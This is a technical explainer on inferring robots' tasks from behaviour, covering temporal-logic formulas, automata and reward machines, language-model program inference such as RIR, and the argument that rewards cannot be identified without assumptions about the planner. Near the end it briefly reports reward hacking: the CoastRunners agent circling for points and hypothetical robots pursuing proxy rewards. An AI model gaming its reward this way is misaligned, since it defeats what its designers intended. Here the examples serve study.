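Fahim and colleagues also tried six common types of formula. Their new method recovered part of the structure in five of them but found no exact match. An older MaxSAT method did worse. In one test, the true rule was that a condition must never hold, and the older method concluded that it must always hold. Part of the new method's advantage came from hints about which readings the formula should mention, and with the same hints the older method improved considerably. The new method was also slower, taking up to 73 seconds on these small problems. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

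Allowing for sensor errors can hide violations of a safety rule. If a robot drives over one lava tile, the recording differs by a single reading from one in which it stayed off the lava. With k = 1, the method can treat that reading as an error and return □¬lava even though the robot broke that rule. An observer can guard against this by setting k from the sensor's known error rate and checking the corrected readings against a second source, such as a camera.

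## Inferring automata and reward machines for tasks that need memory

An *automaton* records the past in a small memory that changes with each event, instead of using operators such as "once" and "since". With two memory states, it can track whether a robot has made an even or odd number of deliveries, which no LTL formula can do.

### A task as a table of memory states

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of memory states, a list of possible inputs, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input, a starting state, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a sequence of inputs if the sequence leads to an accepting state, so it is another way to write a Boolean specification.

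In the grid world, the inputs are the special tiles, and plain tiles change nothing. If the run ends when the robot recharges or breaks a rule, this table describes the whole task:

| Memory state | After lava | After water | After drying tile | After charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start) | Failed | Wet | Dry | Recharged |
| Wet | Failed | Wet | Dry | Failed |

"Recharged" is the only accepting state. In the original run, the memory state goes from Dry to Wet, back to Dry and then to Recharged.

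A *reward machine* is an automaton whose transitions give rewards. The machine for this task could give 1 for going from Dry to Recharged and 0 for any other transition. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues explain in *Reward Machines* (2020) that such a reward depends only on the current step once the state includes the position and the memory state. Ordinary planning and IRL methods therefore work on these combined states.

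*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes each memory state as a record of how far the agent has advanced towards its goal. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one memory state. With more states, a reward machine can represent tasks with sequences, loops and conditions, but the number of states is finite, so the reward can't depend on a count that grows without limit.

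Someone who knew the table could use it to track the robot's memory state from the tiles it visits. But an observer trying to infer the task sees only where the robot is and what it does, and has to work out how many memory states there are and what moves the robot between them. With four memory states and four kinds of tile, there are about 69 billion ways to fill in the table and choose the accepting states, although many of these describe the same task.

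### Turning surprise into guessed labels

SAT solvers can find both small formulas and small automata, but they need labelled failures. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) avoid this requirement in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* by guessing the labels.

In their example, a simulated agent slips into water, visits a drying tile and then heads for a charger. If its task were only to reach a charger and avoid lava, the detour would be surprising, because a shorter route was open. The detour would make sense if the shorter route counted as a failure. Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS) makes guesses of this kind automatically:

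1. Find small automata that agree with all the labels guessed so far, and pick one as the candidate. At the start there are no labels.
2. Calculate how a maximum-causal-entropy agent with this task would act. The *surprise* of the demonstration is −ln P, where P is its probability under that policy.
3. For each point where the agent could have left the demonstrated path, calculate how the surprise would change if leaving there were worth slightly more or less.
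4. Choose a point where the effect is large, and generate a likely trace that leaves the path there. If making that departure less valuable would reduce the surprise, choose a trace that the candidate accepts and label it a failure. If making it more valuable would reduce the surprise, choose a trace that the candidate rejects and label it a success.
5. Add the new label to the list and return to step 1.

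Most failure labels come from routes the agent could have taken but didn't, while success labels tend to come from risky actions. For example, an agent's risky move along the edge of a water tile is less surprising if some traces that pass through the water still count as successes.

DISS scores each automaton by adding its size to the surprise of the demonstrations, and lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate gives the wet robot's step north at the junction a probability of 0.12, and adding a "wet" memory state raises this to 0.88. The step's surprise falls from 2.1 to 0.1. If the extra state adds 5 to the size, it improves the score only when the demonstrations contain at least three such steps. The search sometimes accepts a worse score, and it returns to one of its best candidates every ten rounds, so it can recover from a bad guess.

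Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on simulated runs in an 8-by-8 grid, where wind pushed the agent down on 1 in 32 moves. In the first experiment, DISS was given a single unfinished run and the rules that the agent had to recharge and avoid lava. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the second, DISS was given two complete runs and could return any automaton over the four tile types. The score improved sharply at about round 15, when DISS found that touching lava leads to permanent failure. In both experiments, DISS needed far fewer rounds than a search that listed automata by size or one that chose the departure points at random.

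The best automata from both experiments included the rule about drying off before recharging, but they differed from the true automaton on some sequences that hardly affected behaviour in that grid within the 15 steps the planner considered. Some other automata had the same score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also simplified the problem by removing plain tiles from the traces and merging repeated tiles, which steered the search away from automata that count steps.

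DISS can also guess the wrong label for a trace if two actions have the same effect. For instance, a robot in a corner may stay where it is whether it tries to go north or west. DISS may treat the action the robot didn't take as a worse alternative and label the resulting trace a failure, even though it is the same as the demonstrated one. The proposed fix is to treat all actions as equivalent until some candidate task gives them different values.

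A later paper, *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the guessed labels are often not enough by themselves. It combined DISS with a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, which read a description of the task and judged whether sequences of tiles were acceptable. In one example, the labels guessed from the demonstrations included "water, dryer, charger" as a success and "water, charger" as a failure. Without queries to the language model, the search never matched the true automaton's score before it ran out of rounds. With more queries it did better, and many runs found exactly the right automaton. Letting the model answer "unsure" also helped, because otherwise it invented answers that added false rules. But even when the description contained every rule, the search needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations to find a good automaton. Someone watching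 an unfamiliar robot may have no description to give the model, and would then have to rely on the guessed labels alone.

### Different actions in the same place

An observer who knows how a robot acts after many histories can find its memory states without guessing which traces are failures. Suppose a robot at the junction goes north 88% of the time after touching water, but only 12% of the time if it has stayed dry. Its position is the same in both cases, so its memory state must differ. If it acted the same way in both cases, its memory state could still differ, because two memory states can lead to the same choice.

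Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, build a method on this fact. The observer sees the robot's positions and actions and knows the label of each position, such as "water" or "charger". They don't see the rewards or the memory states. The method has five steps:

1. For each position and each sequence of labels that could have led there, record the probability of each action.
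2. List every pair of label sequences that lead to different action probabilities in the same position. The two sequences in a pair must end in different memory states.
3. Create a true-or-false variable for each possible transition, such as "water moves the machine from state 1 to state 2". Require every label to lead from each state to exactly one state.
4. Ask a SAT solver for a machine with one memory state that separates every pair on the list. If there is none, try two, then three, and so on.
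5. Combine the memory states with the positions and use IRL to find rewards for the transitions.

At the junction, "water" and "no water" need different memory states, so one state isn't enough. "Water" and "water, then dryer" also need different states. The robot acts the same way after "water, then dryer" as it does when it has never been wet, so the solver can use one memory state for both, and two states are enough. This merger comes from the preference for small machines, and the robot might still have a separate memory state for having dried off that never affects its actions.

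Steps 1 to 4 require only that the robot's action probabilities depend on its position and on the state of some machine that responds to the labels. The robot need not act optimally. Step 5 also requires the transition probabilities and assumes that the robot is soft-optimal. Even then, the rewards within the machine have the same ambiguities as any inferred reward function.

Along with the robot's position, the observer must record everything else physical that affects its choices. If the observer doesn't record battery level, for example, the method will treat the robot's returning when its battery is low as part of the task's memory.

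Shehab and colleagues prove that the observer never needs histories longer than |S|·u², where |S| is the number of positions and u is an upper limit on the number of memory states. If the true machine and the inferred machine run side by side, each moment combines a position, a true memory state and an inferred memory state, so there are at most |S|·u² combinations. A longer history must repeat a combination, and the observer can cut out everything between the two occurrences without changing the combination it ends in. Any difference between the machines that appears after a history longer than |S|·u² therefore also appears after a shorter one.

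In practice, much shorter histories can be enough. In one test, a simulated robot patrolled four rooms in order on a 4-by-4 grid. The limit was 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but histories of six steps were enough to recover the true machine. When the researchers added a hallway between the rooms, the robot took longer to reach each room and the method needed nine steps.

### Machines that no observation can separate

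Two reward machines are *policy-equivalent* in an environment if soft-optimal agents for both have the same action probabilities in every position after every history the environment allows. Shehab and colleagues prove that their method finds a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, but not necessarily identical to it.

Suppose the drying tile fills the only doorway to the charger. One reward machine has the Wet state from the table above and gives reward only for recharging while dry. A second machine has no Wet state and gives reward for recharging in any condition. Every robot that reaches the charger has just dried off, so the two machines give the same reward on every possible run. Robots with either machine act identically, however long the observer watches. If someone opens a second doorway, a wet robot with the first machine will still go to the drying tile, while one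 with the second may go straight to the charger.

In one of the researchers' own tests, a simulated robot had to stack blocks in two arrangements, in order, without making a forbidden arrangement on the way. Success gave a reward of 1 per step forever, while the forbidden arrangement gave 0.2 once and then nothing. The true machine had four memory states, including one for success and one for failure. In those two states, the robot's later actions couldn't change its reward, so it moved blocks at random. The solver returned a machine with only three memory states.

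A single final state can replace the two because the rewards can move to the transitions. With the test's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 100. A machine could instead give a one-time reward of 100 for completing the task and 0.2 for the forbidden arrangement, and the robot would make the same choices up to that point. But the machine would no longer record whether the robot had succeeded, which would matter if someone later gave the robot a way to recover from failure. The solver found more than 1,000 machines that fitted the same histories when it was allowed four memory states.

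### From exact policies to recorded traces

In practice, an observer has to estimate the action probabilities from a limited number of traces, and may mistake chance variation for evidence of memory. Shehab and colleagues therefore count two histories as different only when there is enough data to be confident, using a standard bound on how far observed frequencies can differ from the true probabilities.

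With two possible actions and a 5% error limit, the bound requires about 16 visits to the junction after each history if the robot is observed going north on 88% of visits after one history and 12% after the other. If the rates are 55% and 45%, it requires about 877. The observer has to take the robot through the relevant history before each visit, so repeatedly placing it at the junction wouldn't provide this evidence.

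Some pairs will still be wrong, so the researchers use a MaxSAT solver that can ignore a few of them. They tested it on a million traces from a simulated two-joint robot arm that had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. The control code switched to the next target as soon as the arm reached the current one, so the arm had a hidden memory state. Between 1.4% and 1.9% of the pairs were wrong. The ordinary solver found no machine that fitted every pair, but the MaxSAT solver found two machines. Removing the wrong pairs by hand gave the same two, so the remaining ambiguity came from what the traces contained.

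This test comes closest to explaining a robot, because the observed agent was a trained controller rather than a calculated optimal policy. But the observer knew which positions counted as targets, and a million runs would be hard to collect from a physical arm.

The researchers also applied the method to 200 short traces of thirsty mice in a maze. Limited to two memory states, it found a machine that changes state when the mouse reaches water, which matches earlier findings that mice first look for water and then explore or go home. The inferred rewards explained much less, because the policy they predicted was at a distance of 2.66 from the observed one, compared with 2.97 for a policy that chose actions at random. The change in behaviour at the water is therefore better supported than any account of what the mice wanted before or after it.

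### When the observer does not know the labels

An observer who knows the labels in advance already knows which places might matter to the task. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. The observer sees only positions and action probabilities, and the solver groups positions by label while building the machine. The limit of |S|·u² on the length of histories still applies.

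In one test, a simulated warehouse robot moved back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point on a 4-by-4 grid while avoiding four dangerous cells. From histories of up to nine steps, the method recovered the true machine and correctly grouped the cells into pickup, drop-off, danger and everything else. The 12 solutions it found differed only in the numbering of the labels and memory states. The method also recovered the machine for the four-room patrol.

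For the patrol, nine-step histories produced 414 million pairs that had to end in different memory states, and storing them took about 25 GB. Shehab and colleagues therefore start with short histories, which leave many candidate machines, and then look for pairs of longer histories that would eliminate as many candidates as possible. The best pair ends in the same memory state under half of the candidates and in different states under the other half. This approach narrowed the candidates to the true machine by a depth of 13 steps in 97% of the patrol trials, using about 0.15 GB for the pairs. The average running time fell from two hours to one.

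The solver can group four cells by their shared effect on the robot's memory, but the observer has to look at the warehouse to learn that they are dangerous. The method also assumes that the observer can obtain exact action probabilities after any history, as the researchers could in simulation. With a physical robot, the observer would have to estimate them from repeated runs. The patrol search used about 10,300 histories, so even 16 repeats of each could take more than 160,000 runs. A robot that slips also won't always follow the history the observer wants to repeat.

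## Inferring open-ended task programs with language and vision models

A robot clearing a table might be sorting objects by colour, leaving the fragile ones until last or putting away everything except the fruit. An observer can't list every such goal in advance. With ten objects and three places to put each one, there are 59,049 possible final arrangements, and a list of them wouldn't include the rule behind them. A rule like "put the fruit in the bowl", unlike "put this apple in the bowl", also applies to a table with different fruit.

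Inverse planning has to run a planner for every goal on its list, and it can't return a goal that isn't on it. Recent methods therefore use a language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, to propose a few goals that might fit the behaviour. A planner or a probabilistic model then scores them.

### Guessing a word from a few blocks

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied a simple version of this approach. A simulated agent stacked lettered blocks to spell an English word, and the observer had to guess the word. Ramírez and Geffner's version of the task had 20 candidate words, but in this one the observer had no list, and the blocks in a single scene could spell between 145 and 807 words.

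The method extends SIPS, which simulates agents that plan a little at a time. The method guesses which word the agent is spelling with an n-gram model, a simple language model of how often letters follow one another. If the agent puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", the n-gram model may suggest "pink". If the agent then puts "t" on top of the "p", it would have to take the "t" off again to spell "pink", so inverse planning makes "pink" improbable and the method usually drops it.

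The method divides each new guess's score by the probability that the n-gram model proposes it, so that a word doesn't become more probable just because the model proposes it often. It also uses a separate prior based on how common the word is.

The researchers compared the method's guesses with those of 100 people, on a scale where 1 means identical. The method scored 0.35 when limited to two guesses at a time, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every possible word and 0.30 for the n-gram model alone. Two random halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other. These differences are small, but in scenes like the "pink" example, both people and the combined method were much more accurate than the n-gram model alone.

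The two-guess version also resembled people in its mistakes. In one scene, the first moves suggested the wrong word, and both were slow to give it up. An observer who wants the right answer about a robot would do better to keep more guesses, since the average probability the method gave to the true word rose from 0.15 with two guesses to 0.18 with ten.

### Tasks written as programs

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, consider a much larger class of goals, which they write as short Python programs. A program takes the objects in a scene and returns the goals, their order and any constraints on how to achieve them. A simplified example is:

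```python
def task(scene):
    fruit = [x for x in scene if x.kind == "fruit"]
    utensils = [x for x in scene if x.kind == "utensil"]
    return Sequence(
        Achieve({In(x, bowl) for x in fruit}),
        Achieve({In(x, cup) for x in utensils}))
```

On a table with an apple and two forks, this program returns "apple in the bowl" and then "both forks in the cup". On another table, it returns different goals. Programs can also count objects, compare sizes and include conditions. One of the paper's test tasks is to move the circles to the top right if there is a triangle, and otherwise move the boxes there.

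Rational Inverse Reasoning (RIR) infers a program from one to three demonstrations:

1. Rebuild the scene as a list of objects and facts, such as "the spoon is in the cup", and track how the facts change.
2. Show the demonstrations to a vision-language model and ask for several short, general programs that would explain them.
3. Check whether each demonstration satisfies each program. A program that fails this check gets a score of zero.
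4. Use a planner to find other ways of doing the task, and calculate how probable the demonstrated way was among them.
5. Correct the score for how specific the task is.
6. Give the scores and any errors back to the vision-language model, ask for better programs and repeat.

In simulation, the first step is easy because exact positions are available. For a real robot arm, a vision-language model names the objects in the camera images, and other software outlines them, measures their depth and builds a 3D model of each. The system then assumes that an object in the gripper moves with the gripper and everything else stays still.

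In the paper's example of the last step, the demonstrator put fruit in a bowl and then utensils in a cup. A candidate program that put the utensils first scored zero, and the vision-language model received a message about which stage was out of order. Another program with the right order scored 0.08. The model then proposed a version that also kept the utensils upright, on the grounds that this is a common-sense way to put long tools in a cup, and the score rose to 0.12.

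### When a detour is evidence

RIR treats a plan as a sequence of steps, such as "pick up the box, put it on the left", and leaves out the exact motions. It applies the Boltzmann-rational model to whole plans, so the probability of a plan under a given task is proportional to exp(−β × cost). RIR compares the demonstrated plan with the alternatives that the planner finds, so a detour is improbable only if one of them has a lower cost.

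Suppose a robot moves a blue box to the left and then a red circle to the top-right corner. Its task may be only to put the circle in the corner, or it may also include moving the box to the left. If the box started in the corner, the robot had to move it for either task. Suppose also that moving the box down would have taken the same effort. The demonstrated plan then has a probability of 0.5 under the circle-only task and 1 under the two-part task, so it favours the two-part task by only 2 to 1.

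If the box was never in the way, the robot could have moved the circle directly, at a cost of, say, 4 units less. With β = 0.5, the demonstrated plan then has a probability of only 0.12 under the circle-only task, and the demonstration favours the two-part task by more than 8 to 1.

This works only if the planner finds the more efficient plan. To save time in the two-dimensional tests, RIR evaluated at most five candidate plans when scoring a task. If the direct route is not among them, a deliberate detour looks necessary. Conversely, if the planner finds a short route that the robot's own software would never generate, a detour that the robot couldn't avoid looks deliberate. An observer explaining a robot's actions therefore needs a planner with the same limits as the robot's.

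### The specificity correction

Some requirements take no extra effort to meet, so comparing plans by effort doesn't reveal them. Suppose a robot puts a mug upright on a coaster. Its task could be to put the mug down, to put it on the coaster, or to put it on the coaster and keep it upright. If all three take about the same effort, the comparison gives little reason to favor one over the others.

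The specificity correction accounts for how often a robot with the looser task would meet the stricter requirement by chance. If only 5% of the low-effort ways to put the mug on the coaster keep it upright, a robot without that requirement would keep it upright one time in 20, while a robot with the requirement would do so every time. Seeing the mug stay upright therefore favors the stricter task over the looser one by a factor of 20.

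The same result follows from the probabilities of individual motions. RIR assumes that a robot chooses among the motions that satisfy its task, with cheaper ones more likely. Let Z be the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all of those motions. For any motion that satisfies both tasks,

P(motion | stricter task) / P(motion | looser task) = Z(looser) / Z(stricter) = 1 / 0.05 = 20

The stricter task allows fewer motions, so each one is more probable. The table extends the example by assuming that 10% of the efficient ways to put the mug down leave it on the coaster. It shows how likely two possible observations are under each task, relative to the loosest task.

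| Task | Share of cheap placements that satisfy it | Mug kept upright on the coaster | Mug on its side on the coaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mug down | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Put it on the coaster | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Put it on the coaster and keep it upright | 0.5% | 200 | 0 |

RIR estimates these shares by having the planner generate many efficient motions for the looser task and counting how many also satisfy the stricter one. Of 200 samples, only about one would satisfy the strictest task in the table, which is too few for a good estimate. RIR can instead use an intermediate task. About 20 of 200 placements would land on the coaster, and about 10 of 200 coaster placements would stay upright. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.5%.

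The information-gain score for temporal-logic formulas makes a similar trade-off, but it compares the observed agent with one that acts at random, while RIR compares it with one that does the looser task efficiently. RIR's comparison helps when a robot avoids lava only because the lava isn't on its way. Nearly all robots doing the looser task efficiently would avoid the lava too, so RIR's correction would give almost no support to a rule against lava.

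The correction can also apply to the order of goals. Suppose a robot puts away three pieces of fruit and two utensils, and every order is equally efficient. A robot with no rule would put away all the fruit first one time in ten, so one such run supports a "fruit first" rule over no rule by 10 to 1. But if the software handles fruit first for some other reason, such as alphabetical order, three runs would support the false rule by 1,000 to 1.

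### How often RIR finds the right task

Zandonati and colleagues tested RIR on 35 tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world, where a person steers a dot that can grip and move coloured shapes. In 25 of the tasks, the main difficulty was working out which shapes belonged where. The other ten added more complex rules, such as conditions, counting or a required order.

For comparison, the same vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, revised its own programs without the planner's scores. It still received the full scene description and a list of plans that fitted the demonstration. The table shows how often the behaviour planned from the inferred program satisfied the true task in a new scene, with standard errors.

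| Tasks | Demonstrations | RIR | Without planner scores | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30.4% ± 2.5 | 18.7% ± 2.2 | 11.7 |
| Spatial | 3 | 58.9% ± 4.4 | 22.4% ± 2.9 | 36.4 |
| Spatial with complex rules | 3 | 24.0% ± 4.3 | 14.5% ± 4.0 | 9.5 |

With two more demonstrations, RIR's success on the spatial tasks nearly doubled, while the comparison method improved slightly. On the tasks with complex rules, the difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

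Planned behaviour can be right even when the inferred task is wrong. If the true task is to put a shape in either top corner, a program that always chooses the top-right corner succeeds every time. The researchers therefore also measured *comprehension*, how often the inferred program was equivalent to the true one. GPT-4o judged equivalence, and people checked its judgements. In the two-dimensional tests, comprehension was lower than success.

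Twenty-three people also described the tasks after watching the same videos. RIR scored higher on comprehension with three demonstrations than people who had seen one. People who had seen three scored higher than RIR's top answer, but RIR matched them when the right program only had to be among its five best answers.

The researchers then used a Franka FR3 robot arm for four longer tasks, including stacking blocks in rainbow order and sorting blocks into bowls of the same colour. A person controlled the arm through a virtual-reality headset, and each demonstration took two to four minutes. The results differed by measure:

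- Comprehension was 75% with either one or three demonstrations. Without the planner's scores, it was zero.
- Planned behaviour satisfied the true task in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the figure after three demonstrations was 10%.
- For physical execution, the paper describes the failures but gives no overall success rate. The arm mainly failed by missing or dropping objects, because it followed its plan without correcting for errors.

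The 75% is three tasks out of four, in 12 trials, so a different set of tasks could give a very different figure. Planned behaviour scored lower than comprehension because the planner sometimes failed in cluttered scenes even when the program was right. An observer who only wants to explain a robot can ignore those failures, so comprehension is the more relevant measure.

In both sets of tests, a person steered the robot, so RIR inferred human goals from the robot's movements. A robot acting on its own may fail in ways that a careful demonstrator would not, and RIR handles some failures badly. If the arm hovers over the coaster but puts the mug down elsewhere, RIR gives the coaster task a probability of zero. It can handle an arm that first puts the mug in the wrong place and then moves it to the coaster. The maximum-causal-entropy method for formulas is better suited to failed attempts.

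### Using the language model as the judge

RIR's planner needs a detailed description of the robot's possible actions and their effects, which takes expertise to write. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead of a planner to answer questions about what people in stories and videos want or believe. The language model proposes possible goals and beliefs and estimates how probable the person's actions would be under each. The method then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another factor, such as what the person could see, or considers earlier parts of the story.

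AutoToM averaged 80.9% on five sets of questions, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o answering directly. GPT-4o was also the language model inside AutoToM, so the improvement came from how the method organised the reasoning. But Zhang and colleagues found that the language model's probability estimates could be inaccurate when several hypotheses were similar. This is a serious weakness for explaining a robot's actions, because the choice between hypotheses may depend on whether another route was slightly shorter. A language model has to judge that from a description, whereas a planner can calculate it. The method also stops once its confidence is high enough, even if its answer is wrong.

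It can also help to show the language model what the agent could have done instead. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) pairs each human demonstration with a reference run in the same scene, such as the shortest path, and the language model describes an intention that would explain the difference. In one example, a person packs a paintbrush and the model infers "pack art supplies". The robot can then recognise that modelling clay also belongs in the bag, while a method based on appearance might choose a dish scrubber. However, the paintbrush alone fits "pack painting supplies" just as well, and the clay would be irrelevant to that goal. If nothing else in the demonstrations separates the two goals, the choice depends on the language model's prior.

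An observer may also be able to use what the agent says. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a kitchen robot that uses a person's actions and requests, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", to infer what they are cooking. The robot had no list of dishes to choose from. Across 967 simulated cooking sessions, its top guess was right at 57.5% of steps on average, about the same as the 56.7% for an earlier method that used only dialogue. The true dish was among its top three guesses at 98% of steps, compared with 90% for the earlier method.

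When the robot could also ask roughly two questions per session, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled, its top guess was right at 75% to 79% of steps, depending on the language model. Most of the improvement in the top guess therefore came from asking. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their goals, and only three trials involved real people. Many robots can't answer questions about their goals, and an observer would need to check the answers of those that can.

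### Goals that the model never suggests

Scoring can't recover a task that the language model never proposes. Suppose RIR considers five programs in each of three rounds, and the model proposes the true task once in 1,000 attempts on average. If the 15 proposals were independent, the true task would have about a 1.5% chance of appearing among them. Feedback can improve the later proposals, but this works best when an early one is already close to the true task.

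The model also supplies a prior over what people usually want. This helps when a person is demonstrating a household task, but it can mislead an observer looking for a fault in a robot. Suppose engineers meant to train a robot to tidy a room, but accidentally rewarded it for having few objects in view of its camera. The robot puts everything in a cupboard. A language model would probably propose "tidy the room" and might never propose "keep objects out of the camera's view". In that case, the first task would get a high score without being compared with the second.

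The block-spelling method partly addresses this problem by correcting for how often the n-gram model proposes each word. An observer could do the same with a language model and choose a prior that suits robots better. But the correction only affects goals the model has proposed at least once.

The observer can also add candidates by hand, based on the robot's sensors, its training rewards or the order in which its software stores objects. This may require recording more facts about the scene. In the Franka tests, goals could refer to whether an object was on a surface, in a container or in the gripper. A program about what the camera can see would need another kind of fact, which the observer would first have to think of.

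## When the agent's planning method or beliefs are unknown

Most of the methods described so far make assumptions about how the observed agent turns its goal into actions. RIR, for example, misinterprets a detour if its planner finds a shortcut that the robot's own software would miss. An observer who doesn't know how a robot plans or what it believes about its surroundings has to infer these along with the goal from the robot's actions.

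### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a planner combined with a reward function. The planner is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it covers all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly and ask which pairs of planner and reward function could have produced it.

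An observer who assumes nothing about an agent's planner cannot use the agent's behaviour to rule out any reward. For every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can return the same policy whatever reward it receives.

In the grid world, the wet robot visits the drying tile and then recharges. These five explanations produce exactly the same policy:

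| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Far-sighted: picks the route with the highest total reward | 10 for recharging while dry, −1 per move |
| Indifferent: follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in the observed policy, 0 for any other |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in the observed policy, 0 for any other |
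| Reversed: picks the route with the lowest total reward | −10 for recharging while dry, 1 per move |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. They fit any deterministic policy, including one that drives in circles.

All five explanations predict the same behavior, but they differ on what would count as better performance. An engineer who accepts the far-sighted explanation would look for a faster way for the robot to recharge without getting wet. Under the indifferent explanation, the engineer has no reason to prefer any design, and the reversed explanation suggests keeping the robot away from the charger. If no reward can be ruled out, the engineer also can't limit the risk by choosing a cautious policy. For every policy, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

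Observing the agent in more environments helps when its planner is known. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that a learned reward transfers to new environments if the observed environments have sufficiently different transition probabilities, even when the true reward remains uncertain. More environments are not enough when the planner is unknown, because an indifferent or reversed planner can match the agent's behaviour in those environments too.

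### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

A list of what to do in every state looks much more complicated than "get to the charger dry", so an observer might hope to reject the degenerate explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. The argument goes like this:

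1. Applying a planner to a reward takes very little code. The policy therefore can't be much more complex than any planner and reward that produce it.
2. Turning a policy into a degenerate explanation also takes very little code. For the indifferent planner, the extra code says "ignore the reward and follow this policy".
3. Each degenerate explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation of any kind.

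The shortest program for the policy could search for a route to the charger rather than be a list. An indifferent planner could contain that search and ignore the reward it receives. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs to the far-sighted one, so it is nearly as short.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward, picking the best immediate action and reversing a sign, take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward and every other explanation is extremely long, but choosing that language would require already knowing the true planner and reward.

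Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate explanations, but would still allow a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

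The argument is weaker for some robots than for people. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation of a person is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the exact size of many biases. Their example is anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A robot that uses a standard route search to reach one tile has no such biases. Its true planner and reward may be the shortest program for its behaviour, with the degenerate explanations only slightly longer.

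Even a slight difference in length could matter to a Bayesian observer. If the prior probability halves with each extra bit, an explanation that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. But a program that translates one description language into another is usually much longer than 20 bits, so changing the language could reverse which explanation is shorter. Simplicity would then favour the right explanation only because of the choice of language, which no observation of the robot can justify.

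The observer can instead assume that the robot is reasonably good at getting what it wants. This excludes the anti-greedy and reversed explanations, in which the robot does as badly as possible by its own reward, but not the greedy reward or the zero reward, because the observed policy is optimal for both. Kim and colleagues make this kind of assumption when they limit each agent's shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*. They point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes, and conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind. The result therefore does not rule out inferring goals, but doing so takes more than observations and a general preference for simplicity.

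### When the robot's planner is known

This problem is easier with robots because people design their planning methods. If a delivery robot runs a published route-search algorithm, the observer can read how it turns costs into routes, and faces only the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known. The observer needs to know the planner even when the reward is written down. Suppose a file lists a value of 100 for lava. The robot will avoid lava if its algorithm minimises the total, but seek it out if the algorithm maximises the total.

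Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the value of seeing an agent's code with a poker player named Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win. In one version of her program, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's confident behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. She calls in both versions, but the code shows that she is trying to win in the first and to lose in the second.

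This only works if the variables mean what their names suggest. A variable called "wet" might record the reading of a humidity sensor that responds to steam. An engineer who trusted the name would be wrong about when the robot goes to the drying tile.

A trained network is harder to explain because it turns observations into actions without a marked boundary between planner and reward. Its engineers know the reward they used in training, which is strong evidence about what it learned to do. But the network may have learned to pursue something that only correlated with that reward. If every charger in training stood under a green sign, a network that heads for green signs would have scored as well as one that heads for chargers. Attempts to decode beliefs or goals from the network's activations can add evidence, but someone still has to decide which signals count as a goal.

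The training reward can also differ from what the engineers wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which got a high score by crashing around in circles instead of finishing the race. The written reward explained this behaviour much better than the engineers' intention did.

### Which errors a behaviour model can tolerate

Even if an observer can't identify the planner, a roughly correct model of the robot's behaviour may be enough to infer a roughly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this is true for the three standard models of behaviour, assuming unlimited data. They judge the inferred reward by whether it has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

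| Assumed behaviour model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Includes a wrong weight on randomness, but no simple general rule | A wrong weight on randomness |

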